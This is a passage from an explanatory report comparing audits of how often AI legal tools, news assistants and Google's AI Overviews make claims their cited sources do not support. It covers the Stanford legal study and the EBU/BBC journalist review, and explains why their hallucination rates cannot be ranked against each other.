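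A response counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or "misgrounded". Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, says a misgrounded response describes the law correctly but cites a source that doesn't support the description. For example, a tool might state a rule about eviction correctly but cite a real case that decided something else. A reader who looked up the case would find that it exists, and would have to read the judgment to discover the problem. Stanford HAI suggests that this may be worse than inventing a case, which is plausible because an invented case is easier to catch.

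The 17% to 33% hallucination rates cover more than unsupported content, because answers were judged "incorrect" against the law, not the source. A tool that accurately reported a decision since overturned by a higher court could be faithful to its source and still be counted as hallucinating.

LawNext's *Stanford will augment its study finding that AI legal research tools hallucinate* (2024) objected that the first version of Stanford's study compared the LexisNexis tool with a Thomson Reuters product built for a different purpose. The researchers then added Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, the closer equivalent. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the results with caution because the study appears to have tested earlier versions of the products.

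### Journalists check the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC, used people rather than programs to check responses. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 responses without knowing which assistant had written each one.

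An issue was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader or had a similarly serious effect. At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of responses, with sourcing issues in 31% and accuracy issues in 20%. The sourcing figure is the closest to a rate of unsupported content, but it also includes responses with no links to check. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its responses and had significant sourcing issues in 72%, compared with about 18% for the other three assistants together.

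Some of the errors are clear misreadings. Gemini wrote that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited presents the tariffs as a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. ChatGPT wrote that police reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began during the appeal.

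A Georgian broadcaster asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on the broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk hadn't. The premise was true, but the conclusion didn't follow, because a source that doesn't mention an event neither confirms nor denies it.

Project teams reviewed every issue that the journalists rated as significant, which removes false alarms but wouldn't catch errors the journalists missed. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since they want governments to regulate these assistants and compete with them for readers. That is a reason to look at the examples above, which are easy to confirm, as well as the percentages.

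An earlier BBC study allows a rough comparison. BBC journalists found significant issues in 51% of the 362 responses they rated in December 2024 and 37% of the 237 they rated in mid-2025. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, but the second round probably had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants. The fall in accuracy issues, from 31% to 25%, could be chance.

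*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page from the participating broadcaster DW, mentions plans to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still cited the 2025 figures. Those figures describe products that have since changed models, so they are poor evidence about current assistants.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

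| Audit | What the rate counts | What it has to match | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews, trending searches | Unsupported claims | Any page the overview cites | 11% |
| AI Overviews, health | Unsupported statements, among those with a citation that HallOumi could check | The pages cited for that statement | 43% |
| News assistants | Responses with a significant sourcing issue | The sources the response provides | 31% |
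| Legal research tools | Responses that are incorrect or misgrounded | The law and the cited source | 17% to 33% |

On these figures, Google's product is both the best and the worst. The ranking also depends on whether claims or whole responses are counted. In the trending searches, 11% of claims lacked support, but 58% of overviews had at least one such claim. That is more than the 45% of news responses with a significant issue of any type, but less than the 81% with any issue. Neither comparison is fair, because an overview counts toward the 58% if it has one trivial unsupported detail, while a news response counts toward the 45% only if its problem is serious.

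The audits also treat inference differently. Xu and colleagues allow it but label it separately, so readers can decide for themselves whether to count it as faithful. HallOumi has no explicit rule, only a 50% cutoff on its estimate of entailment. The journalists used their own judgement. They also rated whether each response gave enough context for a non-expert reader, which can catch half-truths, and found a significant problem with context in 14% of responses.

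The audits also used different kinds of questions. Trending searches are mostly about sport and entertainment, where a page often states the answer outright. The health questions averaged 44 words, much longer than an ordinary search. The broadcasters chose questions that their own published reporting could answer, so declining to answer would rarely have been right.

### What an audit can find

Laboratory tests supply the source, so they can't show what happens when a product picks a bad one. Copilot answered a question about bird flu by saying that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC article from 2006. The article may well have reported a trial, but it can't support a claim about the present. Gemini answered Radio France's question about Musk with material from a satirical programme and linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of it. Assistants also made up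 links, including some to the broadcasters' own sites.

Audits also show how often errors occur when the test isn't designed to cause them. The news questions weren't written to produce mistakes, and the trending searches came from the public. FaithBench chose passages on which detectors had disagreed, and *FaithEval* altered its passages, so neither can measure this error rate.

Audits are much weaker at finding causes. An experimenter can remove a passage and ask the question again, but an auditor can't change what a commercial product retrieves. The product may also have used a page it didn't cite, or a data feed like Google's weather service. A claim that is absent from every cited page could therefore still be faithful to the text the model received. Neither readers nor auditors can confirm this without the model's actual input, which the company holds.
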